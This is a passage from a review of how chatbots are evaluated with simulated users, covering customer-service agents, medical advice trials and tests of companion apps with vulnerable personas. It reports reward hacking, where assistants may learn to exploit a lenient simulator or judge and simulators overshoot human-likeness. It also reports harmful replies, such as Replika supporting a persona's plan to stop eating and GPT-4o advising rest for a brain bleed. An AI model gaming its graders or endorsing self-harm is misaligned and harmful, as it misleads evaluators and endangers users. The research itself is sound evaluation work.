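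Individual conversations are more informative than the averages. One simulated customer, following a terse user's profile, asked the agent to cancel "the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four bookings instead of two. Another demanded a refund in capital letters, which the agent took as a request to cancel. Both conversations show how a real customer's manner could lead to an expensive mistake. In a third, the task required the customer to insist on a refund and never accept a cancellation, but a simulator with a hesitant user's profile accepted one at once. τ-bench counted this as the agent's failure, although it was the simulator that had abandoned its task.

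### Turing-RL: a reward for passing as a person

Training on logs teaches a simulator to reproduce the exact message a user wrote, although the same person could have written many others. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proposed rewarding any message that could pass as the user's. Their method, Turing-RL, is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation.

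The simulator sees a user's earlier messages and the current conversation, and writes several possible next messages. A judge model compares each one with the message that the user actually wrote. It gives a score *s* from 1, if it is confident that the real message is the real one, to 7, if it is confident that the simulated message is. A score of 4 means that it cannot tell. The reward is

*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6,

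and training makes messages with higher rewards more likely. The formula treats every score above 5 as a 5. Without this cap, the simulator could earn more by writing messages that seemed more human than real ones, and in early experiments it did.

Wang and colleagues then showed 360 people pairs of messages and asked which one the real user had written. They compared Turing-RL with a simulator trained only on real messages and another rewarded for writing content similar to the real messages.

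| Simulator | Chosen as the real user, chat | Chosen as the real user, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on real messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Rewarded for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

If participants couldn't tell the messages apart, they would choose the simulated one 50% of the time. In the chat result that the researchers treat as the best, they chose it 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points. People therefore found the simulator more convincing than the real users, which is the exaggeration that the cap was supposed to limit. The results near 50% are also ambiguous because guessing would produce the same result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the real message more often than participants did in most comparisons, so some simulated messages that fooled people still differed from real ones in ways a model could detect.

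A simulator can also seem human without saying what the real user would have said. When the simulator received only a summary of the user's traits, without any earlier messages, it seemed about as human but matched the content of real messages less well. Wang and colleagues also tested their simulators in task-oriented conversations, where Turing-RL again seemed the most human of the three, but they did not measure whether the simulated users achieved their goals.

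### HumanLM: matching what users think and want

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, tried to make simulators match the content of people's responses by having them first predict six states behind those responses: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communication. For a news story about a wildfire, the simulator might write that the user feels sympathy for the victims and disagrees with the government's policy. A judge model checks each description against the user's real comment, and the simulator earns a reward for accurate descriptions. It also earns a reward for the final comment, which it writes after reasoning about these states.

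Scoring the states separately gives the simulator more precise feedback. A single overall score might be the same whether a comment gets the stance or the emotion wrong, so it would not show which to change.

The researchers tested HumanLM on six collections of real responses, including book reviews, emails and conversations with chatbots. A judge model scored how well each simulated response captured the main points of the real one. HumanLM averaged 13.2 out of 100, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative. The original model averaged 9.5, and training it only on real responses lowered that to 6.5, perhaps because the model learned people's style but captured less of their meaning.

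The gain was smallest for conversations with chatbots, where HumanLM scored 6.1 and the best alternative 5.8. UserLM scored only 2.5 there, but it could still simulate users realistically. The test measures how well a model predicts the points that one particular person made next, while UserLM learned to imitate users in general. For most evaluations of chatbots, a plausible mix of users matters more than predicting a particular person's next message.

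In another study, 111 people responded to a Reddit post and compared their response with three simulated ones. About 56% called HumanLM's response mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45% for the best alternative. The difference is 12 people, and no participant had a conversation with a chatbot. The judge model also inferred users' emotions and beliefs from their writing alone, and nobody asked the users what they felt or believed. If an angry customer wrote politely, for example, HumanLM would learn to expect calm.

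### The friction that simulators leave out

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared whole sets of conversations, because a single simulated message can seem realistic even if the full set contains far too much praise or far too few mistakes. They collected 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from mental health to job applications, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They compared the conversations on eight dimensions: message length, language, errors, users' intentions, feedback, emotions, knowledge and the personal information users reveal.

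For dimensions with categories, they used total variation distance:

distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of category *i* among real users and *q*ᵢ its share among simulated ones. Suppose 80% of real messages contain no feedback, 10% are positive and 10% are negative, while the simulated shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The distance is ½ × (30 + 35 + 5) = 35 points, which means that 35% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real ones.

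The results below are for UserLM and two of the three prompted models. Each prompted model played either "a human user" or a more detailed persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

| User | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
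| GPT-4o-mini, detailed persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, simple persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

Simulated users generally wrote more, gave more praise and revealed more about themselves than real users. Most of the prompted simulators also made fewer language errors. Detailed personas increased the oversharing, probably because the simulators kept mentioning the background they had received. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users leave out much of the friction in real conversations, so tests may overestimate how well chatbots perform. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure whether the chatbot completed more tasks with simulated users.

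UserLM came closest to real users on most measures, though it had some advantage because many of the conversations came from WildChat, the source of its training data. But its vocabulary was much less varied than real users', while the prompted models' vocabulary was more varied. When writing job applications, it rarely mentioned the colleagues and clients that real users brought up. Its conversations were short partly because the test software rejected any UserLM message longer than 25 words.

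Both trained and prompted simulators have difficulty deciding when to stop. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), real WildChat users took 4.3 turns on average. A simulator trained on the logs stopped after 3.6, while prompted ones continued for 6.5 to 8.6 turns unless they had instructions about length. An assistant that needs five turns to solve a problem might therefore look worse with the trained simulator than with a prompted one.

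Simulated users can also hide an agent's failures by being too cooperative. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a task in which a user wanted image files for a logo and banner. One agent left an empty folder and explained how to make the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called the result "perfect", just as it did when the files were there. In another task, a real user expected a working program to use with a video game, whereas the simulated user helped the agent debug it, so the agent could receive credit for work the simulated user had done.

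### When one simulator both trains and grades an assistant

These faults matter even more when developers use simulators to train assistants, because the judge model's scores serve as rewards and training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. If simulated bicycle customers always mention the broken buckle in their second message, an assistant could learn to send a friendly greeting and wait. Its success rate would rise in training and in tests with the same simulator, but many real customers would never mention the buckle.

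Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of one small assistant with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. One simulator was an assistant model instructed to role-play a user. Another was trained on WildChat in much the same way as UserLM. The table shows the scores, out of 100, that judge models gave the assistants in tests with each simulator.

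| Simulator used in the test | Assistant before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the WildChat simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| WildChat simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New simulator, trained on later WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When the role-player was the test user, both trained assistants seem to have improved by 20 points. The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the original in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no clear improvement. They preferred the one trained with the WildChat simulator to the original in 58.1%.

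Testing with a different simulator put the assistants in the right order, but the role-player's assistant still showed a 12-point gain that people did not notice. A likely reason is that the same judge models had supplied the training rewards, so the assistant could have learned to score well with them. A fully separate test needs a different judge as well as a different simulated user.

Suh and colleagues found no significant gain from using a larger role-player in training either, on a test made from real requests. A larger WildChat simulator raised the resulting assistant's win rate against the original from 68% to 75%. Personas and real opening messages improved the role-player, though it remained behind the WildChat simulator. But in maths and programming, the two training methods produced no significant difference, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than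 on understanding the user.

Another difficulty is that logs record how people reacted to older assistants. The main WildChat simulator learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. As training changes the new assistant, its replies become unlike any in the simulator's data. Google Research's *ConvApparel* proposes a direct test. Researchers train a simulator only on people's conversations with a good assistant, then have it talk to a deliberately bad one. A realistic simulator should show frustration, as people did with the same bad assistant.

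The AI company Humans& used its own simulator, Persimmon (2026), both to train and to evaluate an assistant called Ampersand. Persimmon's score on the company's own test rose from 18% to 48%, but this large gain does not show how much better Ampersand serves people. If Persimmon expresses satisfaction too easily, for example, Ampersand can learn to exploit that in training, and an evaluation with Persimmon will miss the fault.

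Ampersand Tutor, a version for teaching, has also undergone an outside test, TutorMoments, from the research institute Ai2 (2026). Experienced maths teachers chose moments from real tutoring sessions when the tutor had to decide whether to help or let the student keep thinking. The tested model continues the session from each of these moments. Using real sessions makes the situations more realistic, but another language model plays the student, so a good result would not show that real students learn more.

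## Medical advice: expert-written tests, simulated patients and real people

Medical advice is a good subject for comparing simulated patients with expert-written tests and real people, because researchers have tried all three methods and physicians can agree in advance on what a patient should do. It also affects many people, since ChatGPT was receiving more than 40 million health questions a day in early 2026, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

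### HealthBench: criteria written by physicians

OpenAI released HealthBench, an expert-written test of health advice, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a member of the public or a clinician, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply, about ten on average and 48,562 in total, according to HLTH (2025).

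Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, as TechRound explains. A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the software calculates

score = points for all criteria met / total points for the positive criteria.

Suppose someone tells a model that they have had a terrible headache for an hour and asks which painkiller to take. In an invented list of criteria, a reply gets 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for asking whether the pain came on suddenly and 4 for using plain language, and loses 9 for recommending a night's sleep first. A reply that advises emergency care in plain language scores 14 of the 20 possible points, or 0.70. One that asks about the onset in plain language but never mentions emergency care scores 10, or 0.50, which seems generous when the most important advice is missing. A model's average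 score therefore doesn't show what share of its replies are safe.

OpenAI also published two smaller versions. One has 3,671 conversations and keeps only criteria that a majority of several physicians approved. The other has 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of the time did especially badly.

Shah, an outside expert quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, praised the use of physicians' criteria for grading. Judge models do seem to need such help. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) studied two tools that advise patients how urgently they need care. Without reference answers, a judge model graded more strictly than clinicians, and its grades often differed from theirs. Adding reference answers written by clinicians improved agreement for one of the tools.

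OpenAI reported at the launch that its latest models scored higher than doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a 2026 comparison in the journal *Nature Medicine* in which general-purpose models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the specialist medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert on popular medical tests, including HealthBench. The company behind OpenEvidence objected that the general-purpose models might have been trained on the test questions. The company has an interest in saying so, but the objection applies to every model trained since the benchmark's release, because anyone can download HealthBench's conversations and criteria.

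HealthBench can show whether a reply is accurate, leaves out something important or asks a sensible question. But the tested model writes only the last reply in each conversation, so nobody answers its question or decides what to do with its advice.

### The Oxford trial

A team led from the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial to measure what people do with a chatbot's advice, published as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The trial had 1,298 online participants, selected to match the demographics of the UK's adult population, according to the university's summary, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026).

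Doctors wrote ten scenarios, covering conditions from the common cold to gallstones and pneumonia. A group of physicians agreed unanimously on the relevant conditions and the right course of action for each. In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student develops a crippling headache on a night out. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that the text included an important clue (looking down is painful) and distractions such as his regular drinking and recent exams. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and needs to go to hospital immediately.

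The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine. All participants had to say what might be wrong and choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, and had simulated patients discuss them with the same models.

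| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the complete scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | – |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People without a model | 47.0% | – |

People with a chatbot were therefore less likely to name a relevant condition (34.5%) than people without one (47.0%). VentureBeat describes the control group as 76% more likely to succeed, but its success rate was 36% higher. The 76% figure probably comes from a ratio of odds.

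The chatbot groups also did no better than the control group at choosing what to do. This matters more to a patient than naming the condition, since someone can correctly go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. Models alone beat people using them by about 12 percentage points on this task, compared with 60 for naming the condition, partly because the models were worse at choosing the right action. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases but recommended the right action in only 48.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

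### Where the conversations broke down

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often left out important information. One person with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains and vomiting after a takeaway, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

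Small differences in wording could also lead to opposite advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about the student's headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient. The difference has a medical basis, because sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, but a doctor given the second description would ask how the headache began. A single pair of conversations cannot show how much of the difference came from the wording, because a model can answer the same message differently on another attempt.

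Participants often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the complete scenario and in 65.7% of its conversations with people, but at most 34.5% of people's final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by 29 percentage points from the complete scenario to the conversations, and by at least another 31 from the conversations to the final answers.

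Part of the difficulty was choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation. Participants gave an average of 1.33 in their answers, and only about a third of those were correct. Bean and colleagues note that the models' replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart.

These figures show that a test that scores only the transcript can overstate how well a model helps people. Using a judge model to check whether GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition would have given a success rate of 65.7%, about twice the rate at which people got the answer right.

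### How well the other tests predicted these results

All three models did well on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, but The Decoder reports that their performance did not carry over to conversations with people. The comparison did not include HealthBench, which came out after the trial. HealthBench might have been a better guide because its open-ended replies are closer to a real chat than multiple-choice questions are, but it too would not have measured the performance lost after the model replied.

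The researchers simulated patients by instructing a language model to assess its own symptoms using the scenario and the chatbot's help. They told it to use everyday words, keep its messages fairly short, invent no symptoms and use no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, at least 26 percentage points more often than people did. That was still closer to people's success rate than the result of giving the chatbot the complete scenario, which was at least 60 points too high.

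The smaller error would still have led to the wrong decision. Suppose a health service wants to know whether a chatbot would help people more than a search engine, and it knows that people using a search engine name a relevant condition 47% of the time. Simulated patients using the chatbot did so 60.7% of the time, which suggests that the chatbot would be better, but the trial found that it made people's answers worse.

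The simulated patients probably did so well for two reasons. A language model can tell which details of a scenario matter medically, so it may mention them without being asked. It can also recognise which of the chatbot's suggestions fits the symptoms. Telling the model to ignore its medical knowledge is unlikely to prevent either. The simulator in ChatBench had a similar fault before fine-tuning: it rarely made the mistakes that people made. A developer can't tell from the success rate alone which advantage mattered more, but could find out by having people read the simulated conversations and choose the final answer.

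The trial has its own limits. Its participants were not ill and worked from a written scenario. This may have helped them, because the scenario listed symptoms a patient might not think to mention, and someone in severe pain would probably write less clearly. But they also could not check how the pain felt when the chatbot asked, which may have made the task harder. The researchers used the models without the instructions a commercial chatbot normally has, and did not test reasoning models.

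The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with people. But better medical knowledge alone is unlikely to help much, because the models could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time. Newer models would have to ask better questions, which could lead them to the right suggestion more often, and make their main recommendation easier to recognise, so that fewer people might miss it.

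### Replies and newer patient simulators

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) draws a broader lesson from the trial about medical tests, which usually start from a case that somebody has already put into clinical terms. Patients often describe their problem vaguely, play it down or misunderstand it, and doctors take a history to turn these accounts into usable descriptions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A test that supplies the complete history leaves out the work of taking it.

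An expert-written test can also make a model look worse than it is. An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models from 2026 and attributed part of this kind of failure to the exam-style format of the questions. This is a good reason to be cautious about the 51.6% figure, but this paper had no human participants, so it does not show how often people with an emergency would get the right advice in an ordinary chat.

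Other researchers have tried to build more realistic patients. Simpler simulated patients often say too much at once. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, a study of simulated patients who speak Malay, one expert commented that a patient "would not usually describe all symptoms in one sentence". The experts also objected that the simulated patients used formal medical terms instead of everyday ones, and described where a pain was and how it spread with unnatural precision.

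*VeriSim* (2026) deliberately makes its simulated patients communicate badly. With these patients, the scores of two medical models fell by about 16 points, Meditron-70B's from 78.4 to 62.8 and OpenBioLLM-70B's from 79.2 to 63.1. Two human evaluators rated the conversations highly and agreed that 93.3% of those they checked contained no invented symptoms or contradictions of the patient's case. The simulator can therefore make a patient harder to understand without changing the illness, which is useful for finding weaknesses. But the evaluators' approval does not show that real patients would lower scores by as much, and UserLM showed that a simulated user who lowers a model's score is not necessarily more realistic.

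Other checks concentrate on whether the simulated patient sticks to the medical facts. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) varied the language and behaviour of patients who were using a tool for choosing antidepressants. A judge model examined 8,210 medical statements by these patients and found 96.6% accurate. To check the judge, the researchers measured its agreement with people using Cohen's κ:

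κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If two raters agree on 90% of cases but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The judge scored 0.78 overall, but only 0.24 on 292 statements with altered medical details. Human annotators agreed with one another little better on these (0.30). The 96.6% figure is therefore least certain for the statements most likely to be wrong.

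Some simulated patients also fail to finish the conversation. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests models that explain care instructions to patients leaving hospital, using simulated patients who are, for example, anxious, distrustful or likely to play down their symptoms. When GPT-5.4-mini was tested, 16% of conversations with distrustful patients were incomplete, compared with 1% with neutral patients. The study attributes these failures to the patient simulator. If a developer dropped the incomplete conversations, the remaining sample would contain too few of the patients who are hardest to advise.

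*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared patients simulated by language models with people who play patients in medical training. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly well, but they used a wider vocabulary and fewer hesitations and fillers than the role-players did. No model was the most realistic on every measure. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the length of the role-players' answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to how often they repeated words. The role-players had learned their cases from a script, so a simulator could match them and still differ from real patients.

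These studies improve or check the behavioural validity of simulated patients. None repeats the Oxford comparison by giving the same cases to real people and checking whether they reach the same decisions as the simulated patients.

### Predicting what readers find confusing

Simulating a patient might be easier if the patient only had to read something. A hospital could ask a model to read a discharge summary, which tells patients how to look after themselves at home, and report what someone with little education would find confusing. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 99 people and four models.

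The researchers chose four real summaries: one short and simple, one short and difficult, one long and simple, and one long and difficult. Each participant read three of them and answered ten questions about each. Eight were about information, such as whether the reader knew the diagnosis or the names of all the medicines. The other two asked how clear and how difficult the summary was. The models answered the same questions ten times for each persona. Personas differed in education, gender, age, ethnicity and how often they visited a doctor or an emergency department.

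Ma and colleagues numbered the answer options in order and measured the distance between the personas' most common answer and that of the matching group of people. If most people call a summary "very clear" (option A) and most personas choose option C, the distance is 2. The table shows the average distance for each type of question. The last row compares random halves of the same group of people, to show how much of the distance could come from ordinary disagreement in small samples.

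| Source of answers | Clarity, less educated | Clarity, more educated | Information, less educated | Information, more educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.63 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Other people in the same group | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

Every model differed more from people than people differed from one another. The models erred in both directions when simulating confusion, but they underestimated how often readers fail to find information. On three of the summaries, Sonnet 4.5 almost always reported finding facts such as the diagnosis, whereas 54% to 87% of people answered that the information was missing or that they did not know.

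But Sonnet 4.5 also exaggerated how confused less educated people would feel. Its less educated personas gave middling ratings for clarity and called the summaries difficult. Real participants without a college degree most often rated three of the four summaries "very clear" and found all four fairly easy. Their most common answer matched the graduates' on 33 of 40 questions. The personas seem to reflect a stereotype about education that the participants did not fit. A hospital that relied on these personas might simplify the wording of a summary but overlook information that readers could not find.

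Models from the same developer can make very different simulated patients. On questions about whether readers could identify particular facts, Opus 4.6 matched people's most common answer 83% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 matched it only 24% of the time.

Some of the other findings are weaker. Ma and colleagues report that all four models were closer to the more educated group on information questions, but for both Claude models the difference is 0.03, equivalent to moving one of 32 answers by one step. The largest error on any information question may also come mainly from the answer format. When asked which symptoms should prompt a call to the doctor, Sonnet 4.5 always chose "all of the above". People could tick several boxes, and their choices were split almost evenly between fever, chest pain and shortness of breath. If most of them ticked all three, they gave nearly the same answer as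 the model, although the calculation treats the two as four steps apart.

The researchers also used a measure that includes every answer, the expected absolute distance E|*X* − *Y*|, where *X* is a randomly chosen answer from the personas and *Y* is one from people. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was closer to less educated participants on information questions (0.76) than they were to each other (0.82). But the measure rewards predictable answers, so this result does not make Opus 4.6 an excellent simulator. Suppose a third of people choose each of options 1, 2 and 3. A simulator with the same spread of answers has an expected distance of 0.89, while one that always answers 2 scores 0.67. A hospital that selected simulators this way could end up with one that never reports the less common reactions the hospital wants to hear about.

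The participants were healthy people recruited online, and most were under 45. Patients who have just left intensive care may find the same summary harder to follow, so the study does not measure how confused they would be. Its results still show that a model can misjudge ordinary readers even when no conversation is involved.

### What each method contributes

The student's headache shows how the methods can work together. Such bleeding is rare, so a developer who waited for volunteers to bring this problem to a chatbot would see very few cases. Physicians can deliberately include it in the test and specify that any safe reply must send the patient to hospital. An ordinary user told to rest in a dark room might have rated that advice highly.

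The physicians who write the test are less likely to think of every way a patient might describe the headache. A simulator can produce hundreds of descriptions, some that leave out the sudden onset and others that mention it only in passing among remarks about exams and alcohol. This is a good use of simulated patients, because a dangerous reply to a plausible message is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often patients write that message. A judge model can then score the conversations using the physicians' criteria, so the physicians don't have to read them all. One obvious criterion is whether the model asks enough questions, because the clinicians in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* gave both triage tools some of their lowest ratings for this.

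Researchers still need real people to find out whether the student would go to hospital. They also need real people for the control group. A simulated patient without a chatbot would rely on the medical knowledge of the language model behind it, so its answers would be poor evidence of what someone with a search engine would decide.

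## Emotional and psychological risks: simulated vulnerable users

Healthy volunteers could take part in the Oxford trial because anyone can read about a headache and decide whether to go to hospital. But they cannot pretend to depend emotionally on a chatbot, or to hold a delusion, and then report whether the chatbot made the dependence or delusion worse. To measure such harm directly, researchers would have to recruit people who are lonely, suicidal or losing touch with reality and give some of them a model that might hurt them. An ethics board would be right to refuse such a study, whereas testing with simulated users puts no patients at risk.

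The harm may also take weeks to develop. In AI-associated psychosis, psychotic symptoms begin or worsen during intensive or prolonged use of a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) lists three common beliefs: that the user is having a spiritual awakening, that the AI is conscious or divine, and that it returns the user's love. The condition is not a recognised diagnosis, and nobody has established how common it is or whether chatbots cause it. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises tests that send a model one psychotic message, because they cannot detect a gradual decline.

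### AnthroBench and its 1,101 participants

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, which tests how often models behave as if they were human. It tracks 14 behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, claims to have feelings or other inner states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. Some of these behaviours, such as writing "I", are mostly harmless, but others, such as expressing attachment, could encourage dependence.

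The researchers wrote 120 opening questions meant to draw out these behaviours, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" They adapted each question to eight situations involving friendship, life coaching, careers or everyday planning, which gave 960 conversations per tested model. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user for five turns. Three judge models then looked for 13 of the behaviours in every reply, while software counted the pronouns. A behaviour was recorded if at least two judges found it.

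The four tested models, all from 2024, behaved much alike. They used "I" and validated the user's feelings in more than half of their messages, and they seemed most human in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. This shows how much a single-turn test would miss, but it does not show that the behaviour builds up. If a behaviour has the same chance *p* of appearing in each of five replies, the share of first appearances that come in the opening reply is

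*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)⁵).

For *p* = 10%, this share is 24%, so 76% of first appearances would come later even if nothing changed during the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that human-like behaviour was more likely in a reply when the previous reply had shown it. The behaviour may build up over a conversation, or some conversations may invite it throughout.

To compare the test with people's impressions, the researchers paid 1,101 adults to talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. About half used a version instructed to show many of the behaviours, and the rest used a version instructed to show few. On a five-point scale, participants rated the first version 4 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who used the first version would give the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. In their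 written descriptions of the chatbot, participants also treated the first version as a person more often.

This validates one step in the argument, that a version scoring much higher on AnthroBench also seems more human to people who use it. It does not validate the simulated users, because the two sets of instructions would probably have produced different scores with almost any user, realistic or not. The comparison also covers only one pair of versions, which the researchers deliberately made very different, so it cannot show whether people would notice the small differences between the four models. It did not measure harm either. The participants were not selected for being vulnerable, and a chatbot can seem human without making anyone dependent on it.

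Ibrahim and colleagues checked the simulator separately by having crowdworkers read 290 of the simulated conversations. The crowdworkers rated the simulator 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness and the tested models 3.47. But the comparison included no messages from real users, so it shows only that the simulator seemed more human than the chatbots.

### Distressed personas and AI companions

AnthroBench's simulated users make small talk or ask for advice. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) simulated people at higher risk. They used nine personas to test Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. Eight personas had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was a man from the incel community, an online subculture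 of men who blame women for their lack of a partner. Language models drafted the persona descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable.

Each persona first had 40 neutral exchanges with Replika about subjects such as childhood and work, because companion apps may treat a new user differently. It then went through nine risky scenarios, such as planning to stop eating or offering to share bank details. Before each message went out, a second program scored how well it fitted the persona, the scenario and the recent conversation. If the score was below 0.8, the simulator rewrote the message, up to twice.

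The judge model, GPT-5, labelled 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful (the figures for individual personas add up to about 14%). Most of the harm came from Replika agreeing with the personas rather than being hostile to them. When one persona said it would eat nothing the next day, Replika promised its support "no matter what". Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.ai, another companion app, and found 35.7% of replies harmful.

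The examples are stronger evidence than the percentages. In two of the eating disorder scenarios, 62.5% of replies were harmful. The published figures fit 16 replies per persona in each scenario, so this is 20 of 32 replies, from only two conversations. The judge model agreed with human annotators on 86.8% of the 250 replies they checked, barely better than the roughly 85% a program could probably reach by calling every reply safe.

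### Simulators that refuse to play the role

Developers train many models to stop and suggest a helpline when a conversation turns to self-harm. This training interferes when the model has to play the person at risk. Juneja and Lomidze tried seven models as simulators and read the trial conversations. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it stayed close to the personas and rarely refused, added safety warnings or recommended a helpline.

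If a simulator refuses to play severely distressed users, the tested model can look safer than it is. In an invented example, a researcher plans 100 conversations. The user is mildly distressed in 80 of them, and the tested model fails in 5% of these. The user is severely distressed in the other 20, and the model fails in 50%. The overall failure rate is 14%. If the simulator refuses to play 15 of the severe cases, the failure rate in the remaining 85 conversations is 7.6%, almost half the true figure. A simulator might also drop its role only after the tested model has written something dangerous. If the researcher then discards the conversation as incomplete, that failure isn't counted.

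Choosing a model that is willing to play distressed users is therefore reasonable, but it introduces its own selection bias, because all nine personas reflect that one model's idea of how distressed people write. The model may also tone down a persona's despair without refusing, which a count of refusals would not reveal. The program that checked each message added another bias by keeping the simulated users on the scenario's topic. Real people might change the subject or be talked out of a plan, so the harm rates describe users who persist.

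A model may be willing to play a distressed user but get the severity wrong. Juneja and Lomidze had their personas fill in standard psychiatric questionnaires, and every persona scored in the severe or clinical range for its condition. The researchers took this as a sign that the personas were coherent, but a simulator that exaggerates every illness would pass the same check.

### Stable personas with the wrong severity

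In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) tested for such exaggeration. They took five published descriptions of real patients whose scores on a standard eating disorder questionnaire were known. Scores range from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning more severe symptoms. Six models played each patient and filled in the questionnaire, usually 50 times, without seeing the real score.

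| Patient's diagnosis | Real patient's score | Average scores from the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 5.25 | 4.91–5.68 |
| Anorexia with bingeing and purging | 4.30 | 4.86–5.97 |
| Binge eating with night eating | 3.60 | 4.52–5.76 |
| Binge eating disorder | 3.49 | 3.98–5.39 |
| Purging disorder | 2.64 | 4.08–5.37 |

The models played the most severely ill patient fairly accurately but exaggerated the other four. On average, the gap between the bulimia and purging disorder patients shrank from 2.6 points to 0.4. Haase and colleagues call this the "missing middle" because the models have trouble with moderate illness, although they can play severe illness and a healthy persona scored close to zero. The models gave nearly every patient close to the maximum score for dissatisfaction with weight and body shape, but their scores for restricting food varied more.

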